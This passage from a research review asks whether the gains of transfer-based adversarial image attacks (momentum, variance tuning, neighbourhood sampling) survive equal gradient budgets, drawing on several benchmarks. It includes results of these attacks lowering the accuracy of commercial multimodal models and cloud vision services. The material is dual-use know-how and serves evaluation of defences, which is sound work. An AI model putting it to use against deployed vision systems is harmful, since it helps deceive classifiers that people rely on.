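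A default of ten steps is therefore too many for I-FGSM and too few for VMI-FGSM. It overstates the gain from adding momentum to I-FGSM and understates the gain from adding variance tuning to momentum, which was 13.9 points at the default and 17.1 with tuned step counts. But VMI-FGSM's extra steps take a lot of computation, since each one needs a new set of neighbours.

I-FGSM may work better with few steps because its perturbation is larger. With a step size of ε/T and unrelated gradients, as in the earlier estimate, a pixel value's expected net change is 8 grey levels for two steps, 3.9 for ten and 1.3 for 100. MI-FGSM's perturbation shrinks much less as steps are added. A good part of momentum's usual lead may therefore come from testing I-FGSM at a step count that makes its perturbation small.

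This may also resolve a conflict between earlier results. Dong and colleagues found that more steps made I-FGSM worse, while Qin and colleagues found that it improved between ten and 100 steps and then leveled off. Qin and colleagues kept the step size at 2 throughout, so more steps meant more total movement. Under the same assumption of unrelated gradients, the average net change would rise from 4.9 levels after ten steps to about 8.5 after 100, then stay there because of clipping. More steps would therefore shrink the perturbation in Dong and colleagues' experiment and enlarge it in Qin and colleagues', and in both, I-FGSM's success rises and falls with the perturbation's size. The assumption is crude because real gradients are not completely unrelated, but the pattern fits the results well.

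Changing the decay factor μ near its usual value made little difference, and most attacks did best with it at 1.0 or 1.2. Steps slightly larger than ε/T helped several momentum attacks, probably for the same reason they help I-FGSM. Steps that were too large wasted movement at the edge of the permitted range.

How an attack divides its movement between steps can reverse a ranking. With ten equal steps, NI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM 57.4% to 55.6%. With exponentially shrinking steps, the first of which covers 63% of ε, MI-FGSM won 59.9% to 57.9%. Neither schedule needs extra gradients. The paper suggests that gradients close to the clean image transfer better than later ones, so it makes sense to give them more weight. A lookahead based on a long fixed step may also fit poorly with a schedule whose steps are close to zero by the fifth.

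The ranking also depends on the surrogate. VMI-FGSM beat EMI-FGSM by 4.5 points with VGG-16 as the surrogate and by 7.3 with ResNet-18, but by less than a point with DenseNet-121 and with a ViT. EMI-FGSM was two points ahead with a ResNet-50 in the 2026 benchmark. MI-FGSM scored below both in all of these tests, so the broad order seems dependable, but the order near the middle does not.

Wang and colleagues mention two practical details that can shift results further. The newer pretrained ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used model library, were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust than the old ones. Many papers also test adversarial images as unrounded numbers, whereas an attacker normally has to save them to a file. Wang and colleagues recommend using the newer weights and saving the images as PNG or JPEG before testing.

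### Running attacks until success levels off

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argue in *SoK*, a critical survey of attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect, that a fixed number of steps is the wrong basis for comparing attacks. An attacker who prepares images on their own computer has no reason to stop at ten steps if more would help. The paper recommends running every attack until its success on the victims levels off, and equalising computation by running time rather than by number of steps.

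In targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM, which appears to combine momentum with random resizing, was slightly behind the spatial-momentum attack SMI-FGSM after 100 steps. But it ran nearly twice as fast. When both had 30 minutes for each batch of five images, MIDI-FGSM did better, and its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%.

Longer runs do not always help. In an untargeted attack on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the success of SM²I-FGSM peaked at around ten steps, although the surrogates' loss kept rising until the end. An attacker sees the surrogates' loss but not the victim's, so knowing when to stop is harder for an attacker than for a researcher. Success on the surrogates does not show when to stop either, because it reached 100% almost immediately, long before success on the victim stopped improving. Comparing attacks at the plateau shows what they could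 achieve with a good stopping rule, but nobody has a reliable one.

Suya and colleagues also recommend harder tests. They ran their attacks with four surrogates at once, and at ε = 16 almost all of the attacks succeeded on nearly every image against ordinary victims, so the results were too similar to rank the methods. When they halved ε to 8, some success rates fell below 60%. On the adversarially trained Inception-v3, the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. SM²I-FGSM did well in most settings, but VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM beat it on the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2.

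These experiments used only 100 photographs, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and small differences between the curves are weak evidence. The rise from 20% to 80% is too large to be explained by sampling error, and the general point that a comparison at one arbitrary step count can mislead still holds.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks usually need many more steps than untargeted ones. Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues found that most of their targeted attacks were still improving at 40 steps, the number used in earlier work.

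Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. In the 2026 benchmark, a basic untargeted attack computed on four convolutional networks together, with MI-FGSM as the default update rule, fooled the ViT on 32.2% of images and the Swin transformer on 65.3%. The targeted version, apparently computed on the same four networks, succeeded on 0.0% and 0.9%. Attacks designed for targeted use did much better on ordinary victims, but nearly all of them had success rates close to zero on the adversarially trained network.

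Targeted attacks commonly use momentum, including Dong and colleagues' winning entry in the 2017 contest, but there is little evidence on what it contributes over hundreds of steps. The benchmark's targeted tests do not compare I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM with one another, and MIDI-FGSM's success in Suya and colleagues' tests may be due more to its augmentation than to its momentum.

μ = 1 may also no longer suit a run of 300 steps, because every earlier gradient keeps its full weight in the accumulated total. If the normalised gradients are unrelated and equally long, the total is about 3 times as long as a single gradient after ten steps and 17 times as long after 300. A new gradient can then hardly change the total's direction, even if the image has moved far from where the early gradients were computed. With μ = 0.9, a gradient from 20 steps earlier would keep only 12% of its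 weight. That might work better in a long attack, but the decay-factor experiments in *Bag of Tricks* cover only untargeted attacks.

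## Which gains survive equal numbers of gradients?

In the 2026 benchmark, VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7% and MI-FGSM 38.3%, but VMI-FGSM computed 21 times as many gradients. A sceptic would say that this comparison doesn't show that variance tuning caused the difference. Almost any sensible way of using 200 extra gradients per image might have helped, and the simplest, averaging gradients at random nearby points, was already known in 2018. On this view, many newer update rules do the same averaging with a different formula, and a table that lists them all under "ten steps" hides this.

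A sceptic could attribute the gain to extra computation of any kind or to averaging in particular. The evidence supports the second explanation much more strongly.

### Counting the gradients

These are the costs at each attack's published settings:

| Attack | Steps | Gradients per step | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| EMI-FGSM | 10 | 11 | 110 |
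| MEF | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| GGS | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| VMI-FGSM | 10 | 21 | 210 |
| GRA | 10 | 21 | 210 |
| PGN | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| RAP, late start | 400 | 1 for 100 steps, then 9 | 2,800 |

Qiu and colleagues publish a similar count of gradients, with 200 for VMI-FGSM and 2,500 for RAP. The VMI-FGSM figure seems to leave out the gradient at the current image. The RAP figure equals 100 + 300 × 8, which would leave out the gradient for each outer update.

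Running speeds provide a check on the gradient counts in the table. On a ResNet-50, Niu and colleagues measured 4.7 images per second for both VMI-FGSM and GRA, 4.9 for GGS and 2.5 for PGN. Multiplying each speed by the attack's gradient count gives 980 to 1,000 gradients per second for all four, so the counts are almost certainly right.

### More steps are a poor use of the budget

The easiest way to give MI-FGSM 210 gradients is to run it for 210 steps. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how success on the victim models changed with the number of steps for MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and the pre-gradient attack PI-FGSM. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, four surrogates and ε = 16. All three attacks converged within ten steps. Further steps didn't necessarily help and sometimes lowered the transfer rate.

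This agrees with the RAP experiments, in which MI-FGSM transferred slightly worse after 400 steps than after ten. An attacker with a large compute budget therefore gains nothing by running MI-FGSM for longer, so extra computation does not always improve transfer.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite problem in other attacks, such as those based on input augmentation, which had not converged after the few steps that papers usually allow. A ten-step comparison therefore shows momentum attacks at their best but stops many of the others before they converge. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps for every attack, which would reveal both problems.

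### Plain averaging against variance tuning

TA-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, compares variance tuning with plain averaging at the same number of gradients. It covers more than 30 attacks and ten models: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and one MLP-Mixer. Each model serves in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. ε is 8, and every attack takes 100 steps.

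Li and colleagues compared variance tuning with a baseline that averaged gradients taken under the same kind of noise. Both methods used 20 gradients per step. On average over the ten surrogates, the baseline lowered the victims' accuracy more than variance tuning did. The result was the same when they capped the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel.

Two other attacks failed the same test. One uses gradients at scaled and noisy copies of the image, and the other penalises interactions between regions of the perturbation. Estimating those interactions involves removing random patches of the perturbation, and a baseline that removed patches and averaged the gradients beat the penalty. Removing patches may therefore explain part of the penalty's effect, which weakens the case that smaller interactions cause transfer.

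The test may have been a little unfair to variance tuning. Li and colleagues first compared the other attacks in its group without momentum. If they also tested variance tuning that way, it was at a disadvantage, because momentum cancels most of the single-point gradients in its formula. If each gradient has independent noise with variance 1, a variance-tuned step without momentum has a noise variance of 2.05, compared with 1 for an ordinary gradient and 0.05 for the average of 20 gradients. The sampling radii may also have differed, since the noise baseline's default was ε and variance tuning's was 1.5ε.

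Both attacks in the ablation by Niu and colleagues used momentum, which removes the first doubt. Plain averaging beat VMI-FGSM by about 16 points across eight victims, with slightly fewer gradients. Plain averaging probably sampled within 32 grey levels, compared with 24 for VMI-FGSM, which may explain part of the gap, especially on the three hardened victims. But two groups using different surrogates and perturbation limits found that averaging does at least as well without the variance-tuning formula, as the algebra suggests.

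### Momentum and lookahead at 100 gradients

TA-Bench also includes a search over combinations of augmentations and update rules. Some augmentation attacks normally average gradients over several copies of the image per step, but Li and colleagues allowed only one copy, so every combination used 100 gradients per image. The best combinations all included the same four augmentations: adding uniform noise, removing random patches of the perturbation, resizing and padding the image, and shifting it. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

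| Update rule | Pixel limit, no augmentation | Pixel limit, four augmentations | Euclidean limit, no augmentation | Euclidean limit, four augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 91.58% | at least 43.37% | 92.31% | 56.09% |
| MI-FGSM | 87.64% | 42.46% | 92.34% | 55.76% |
| NI-FGSM | 87.79% | 42.45% | 92.37% | 55.62% |
| PI-FGSM | 87.64% | 42.42% | 92.26% | 55.61% |

I say "at least" because Li and colleagues list only the ten best combinations under the pixel limit, and the version without momentum isn't among them. It therefore scored at most 43.37%, the score of the tenth combination.

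Under the pixel limit, momentum lowered the victims' accuracy by 3.9 points without augmentation and by at least 0.9 points with augmentation. Lookahead made practically no difference. The four augmentations together lowered accuracy by about 45 points without any extra gradients. Noise alone, with one noisy gradient per step, lowered accuracy from 91.58% to 89.32%.

The columns for the Euclidean limit bear on the older question of whether momentum helps by making the perturbation larger. These attacks took 100 steps of length 1 within a limit of 5. Even if successive steps were unrelated, they would cover a distance of about √100 = 10, so every attack could reach the limit. Momentum could therefore hardly make the perturbation larger, and without augmentation its advantage disappeared. Under the pixel limit, momentum could still enlarge the perturbation. If successive gradients were unrelated,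 I-FGSM would change each pixel by an average of about 4 of the permitted 8 grey levels, and MI-FGSM by about 7.

Dong and colleagues had found a large gain from momentum under a Euclidean limit, but with far less total movement. Ten steps in unrelated directions would reach about a third of that limit, so momentum had plenty of room to enlarge the perturbation. The two results are consistent if perturbation size explains most of the gain.

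The evidence from TA-Bench is inconclusive because the attacks without augmentation fooled fewer than 8% of images under the Euclidean limit, which left little room for methods to differ. The four augmentations left more room, and with them momentum gained between 0.3 and 0.5 points. Even that gain is close to the 0.3-point discrepancy between two of the paper's tables, which list I-FGSM at 92.31% and 92.61%.

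Zhao and colleagues agree with TA-Bench about NI-FGSM but not about PI-FGSM. They found that NI-FGSM outperformed MI-FGSM only in the first steps. In their main comparison, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, PGD scored 43.6%, MI-FGSM 55.8%, NI-FGSM 60.4% and PI-FGSM 66.0%. On a vision transformer, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM scored within about two points of each other. They also varied how many past gradients determine the lookahead, from one (PI-FGSM) to 100 (NI-FGSM), and success fell as the number rose. In targeted attacks, PI-FGSM eventually averaged 9.4%, while MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM stayed below 3%.

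The normalisation problem described earlier may be one reason for the disagreement. If TA-Bench's code divides by the L1 norm, as the printed formula does, the lookahead barely moves the image and all three attacks effectively become MI-FGSM. The smaller ε may also contribute. Measuring how far PI-FGSM's lookahead moves the pixels would be a useful first step in testing whether its advantage is real.

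### Resizing instead of noise

Random noise may not be the best way to vary the image when an attacker computes 20 gradients per step. Zhao and colleagues compared variance tuning, which they class as noise augmentation, with "diverse inputs" (DI), a 2019 method that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, DI scored 76.5% and variance tuning 68.6% when both used 20 copies. DI with one copy scored 65.4%, so comparing it with 20-copy variance tuning would make variance tuning look better.

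Using more copies improved all five augmentation attacks in the test, and DI and shifting always did best. Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the variety of its copies, which they measured by how much the augmentation changed the surrogate's score for its top prediction. The change was 0.23 for DI and 0.00009 for noise. But it was only 0.0017 for shifting, which still did nearly as well as DI, so the measure doesn't predict the rest of the ranking very well.

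Results from two other papers give almost the same gap between variance tuning and DI. DI normally uses one resized copy per step, so in these comparisons it probably used about a twentieth as many gradients as variance tuning.

| Experiment | DI, one copy | Variance tuning, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Qiu and colleagues, Inception-v3 to three networks | 67.1% | 70.3% |
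| Niu and colleagues, ResNet-50 to eight networks | 45.5% | 48.1% |

MI-FGSM scored 51.4% in the second experiment and 28.6% in the third. Resizing therefore gained about 16 points over MI-FGSM with no extra gradients, and variance tuning gained about 19 with 200 extra gradients. This is probably the most damaging comparison for variance tuning, because an attacker could have got most of its benefit from resizing while computing no more gradients than MI-FGSM.

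Resizing and neighbourhood sampling also work well together. When Niu and colleagues resized the images inside GGS, its average over the eight victims rose from 79.9% to 89.1%, and resizing doesn't require more gradients. A new sampling rule should therefore have to beat plain averaging over resized and noisy copies, a much stronger baseline than MI-FGSM.

### More points per step

If averaging cancels noise, each extra point should help less than the one before. With independent noise, the error of an average over N points is proportional to 1/√N. Going from one point to 20 reduces the error by a factor of about 4.5, and going from 20 to 40 reduces it by a further factor of about 1.4.

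Niu and colleagues varied N for VMI-FGSM, GRA, PGN and GGS. All four improved a great deal as N rose to about 15 points. GRA, PGN and GGS kept improving after that, but VMI-FGSM gained little more.

VMI-FGSM may level off because its momentum total retains a single-point gradient, which sampling more neighbours does not remove. By the earlier noise estimate, raising N from 20 to 100 cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.1 for plain averaging, but only from 1.45 to 1.09 for VMI-FGSM. If this estimate is right, a larger budget makes variance tuning look worse relative to plain averaging.

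PGN computes two gradients for each of its N points, so a fair comparison is between PGN at N = 10 and the other attacks at N = 20. If these curves are plotted against N, PGN appears to need half the computation it actually uses.

### Do the newer rules beat averaging?

The strongest argument against the sceptics is that attacks using the same number of gradients still differ widely in how well they transfer. Qiu and colleagues raised EMI-FGSM's budget from 110 to 200 gradients and compared it with the variance-tuning attacks and neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), the early version of MEF. The table gives results for examples crafted on Inception-v3, and its "ordinary" column is an average over six victim models.

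| Attack | Gradients per image | Ordinary victims | Hardened Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | about 200 | 70.9% | not given | not given |
| VNI-FGSM | about 200 | 76.9% | 44.4% | 26.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | about 200 | 79.4% | 33.5% | 17.7% |
| NCS | 200 | 89.3% | 71.1% | 51.9% |
| PGN | 400 | 86.7% | 65.0% | 45.3% |

Computation alone doesn't explain the gains, since NCS leads VMI-FGSM by 18 points while using essentially the same number of gradients. The extra gradients did little for EMI-FGSM, which was only about two points better on Inception-v4 than in the PGN paper's almost identical set-up with 110 gradients.

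But the table has no row for plain averaging, which also beats variance tuning. The PGN paper includes a rough substitute. Its version with a tiny finite-difference step amounts to plain averaging within 48 grey levels, and it scored 85.3% on Inception-v4. On the same victim, Qiu and colleagues measured 75.2% for VMI-FGSM, 82.5% for EMI-FGSM and 91.2% for NCS. Plain averaging with a wide radius would probably rank above VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM, and about six points below NCS.

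NCS moves each sampled point slightly, which needs no new gradients. Without this move, it would be plain averaging, apart from a penalty on the spread of the losses with a weight of only about 0.0006. Qiu and colleagues found that transfer improved as the move grew to 2.4 grey levels and fell sharply from 3.2 onward, so the move seems to add something to averaging at the same number of gradients.

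It is less clear that seeking low points is what helps. In its better version, NCS moves a point x to

x − γ · sign(g̃ₜ₋₂ − g̃ₜ₋₁)

where the two terms are stored gradients from the last two steps and γ is the size of the move. The subtraction reverses both signs, so the most recent gradient pushes the point uphill and the older one pushes it downhill. That is hard to describe as a search for the worst case.

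The MEF paper reports that its attack beats PGN by four points with half as many gradients and by eight points with the same number. Results from Niu and colleagues suggest that the four-point lead depends a lot on the surrogate. With 200 gradients for NCS and 400 for PGN, NCS was 8.5 points ahead on five ordinary victims when the surrogate was Inception-v3, about two points ahead on four victims when it was a vision transformer, and two points behind on five victims when it was ResNet-50.

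These comparisons of PGN with averaging are not entirely fair. The version with the tiny finite-difference step computed 40 gradients per iteration, but they came in nearly identical pairs, so it averaged over only 20 different points. Averaging over 40 different points would use the same number of gradients and cancel more noise, so the penalty is probably worth less than the six points estimated earlier. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, PGN averaged 73.8% over the eight victims, ten points more than plain averaging, but it used twice as many gradients and a wider radius.

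GRA scored 70.5% on the same victims, about seven points above plain averaging, with nearly the same amount of computation. But it sampled within a radius of 56 grey levels, compared with 32 for plain averaging, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from GRA's weighting and how much from the wider sampling.

GGS has the cleanest evidence, because it beat plain averaging by 16 percentage points with the same number of sampled points. Against NCS, which also uses 200 gradients, GGS was 8.8 percentage points ahead with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 7.0 ahead with a vision transformer, and 0.8 behind with Inception-v3, over six ordinary models including the surrogate. Where an attack computes its gradients evidently matters considerably. But all these results come from the group that designed GGS, and the comparison with plain averaging used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

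RAP is the least efficient attack in these experiments. With 2,800 gradients it averaged 46.1% on the eight victims, 18 points below plain averaging with 200. However, it clearly beat averaging over resized copies in the targeted test described earlier, with a similar amount of computation. Searching for low points may be worth the extra computation in targeted attacks, where success is rare, but that result comes from a single victim, and the gap almost vanished on another.

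### Does the cost matter to an attacker?

At about 1,000 gradients per second, VMI-FGSM takes a fifth of a second per image, PGN less than half a second, and RAP about four seconds. At these speeds, an attacker preparing a few images has no reason to save gradients. Someone testing a defence should use the strongest attack available, however many gradients it needs.

The gains can also carry over to target models quite unlike the surrogates. Niu and colleagues made adversarial images on three networks together and asked five commercial models released in 2024, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whether each image matched its label. The models recognised 79.2% of the clean images, 74.7% after MI-FGSM, 70.0% after VMI-FGSM, 58.5% after GRA and 47.5% after GGS. The last three attacks use nearly equal numbers of gradients, so choosing better sampling points lowered recognition by up to 22.5 percentage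 points here.

VMI-FGSM, which uses extra gradients for variance tuning, lowered accuracy about six points more than MI-FGSM on three of four Chinese cloud services. On the fourth, Huawei's, MI-FGSM did far better. Because of that odd result, variance tuning shows no gain in average accuracy across the four services, which was 31.1% after MI-FGSM, 32.2% after VMI-FGSM and 15.6% after GGS.

I find the attacker's reply convincing as a point about security, but it doesn't address the sceptics' complaint. They dispute which part of an attack produces the gain, and a gradient that takes little compute can skew that comparison as easily as one that takes a lot.

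### A verdict for each family

The verdicts below concern untargeted attacks unless the table says otherwise.

| Claimed source of the gain | At equal gradients | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Shrinks | It adds little once the attack uses strong augmentation or every perturbation has the same length |
| Nesterov lookahead | Nearly disappears | NI-FGSM's lead fades after the first steps |
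| Pre-gradient lookahead | Disputed | It helps in one large evaluation and does nothing in another |
| Averaging over neighbours | Survives | Extra steps cannot replace it |
| The variance-tuning formula | Disappears | Plain averaging does at least as well |
| Sampling along the path (EMI-FGSM) | Survives against variance tuning, on ordinary victims only | A test against wide averaging would be needed to say more |
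| GRA's weighting | Untested | The wider radius could explain the gain |
| PGN's gradient penalty | Shrinks | Averaging accounts for most of PGN's lead over MI-FGSM |
| RAP's inner search | Disappears; may survive in targeted attacks | Plain averaging does better with far fewer gradients |
| MEF's conditional sampling | Survives, size uncertain | Moving the sampled points helps at no cost |
| Gradient-guided sampling | Survives | It clearly beats random points in a direct comparison |

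I am most confident about the variance-tuning formula and least confident about MEF, whose advantage over averaging could range from one or two points to about six.

### A test that would settle it

A decisive comparison would fix the budget first and let each attack divide it up. With 200 gradients per image, the contestants could be:

- MI-FGSM with 200 steps, once at the image itself and once at a single noisy copy per step
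- plain averaging, MEF and GGS with ten steps of 20 points
- VMI-FGSM and GRA with ten steps of 19 neighbours and the centre
- PGN with ten steps of ten pairs

The single noisy copy is worth including because it separates the effect of sampling widely from the effect of averaging within a step. If the noise is independent, 200 steps with one sample each should cancel as much noise as ten steps with 20 samples each. RAP needs a second round at 2,800 gradients, in which plain averaging would use 280 points in each of ten steps.

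The sampling radius matters as much as the budget. Plain averaging should run at 24, 32, 48 and 56 grey levels, the radii competing attacks use, and the radius for every attack should be tuned on separate photographs and victim models. A second version of the test would resize each sampled copy. A third would cap the perturbation's Euclidean length and allow enough steps for every attack to reach the cap, so that none could win by making a larger perturbation.

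If two attacks disagree on 10% of 5,000 photographs that every victim classifies correctly, the gap between their success rates has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a real difference of one or two points would usually show up. Publishing the outcome for each photograph would let other people calculate the standard error for any pair of attacks. At the speeds Niu and colleagues measured, one attack with 200 gradients would take about 17 minutes per surrogate, so any group that publishes a new update rule could easily run the whole comparison.
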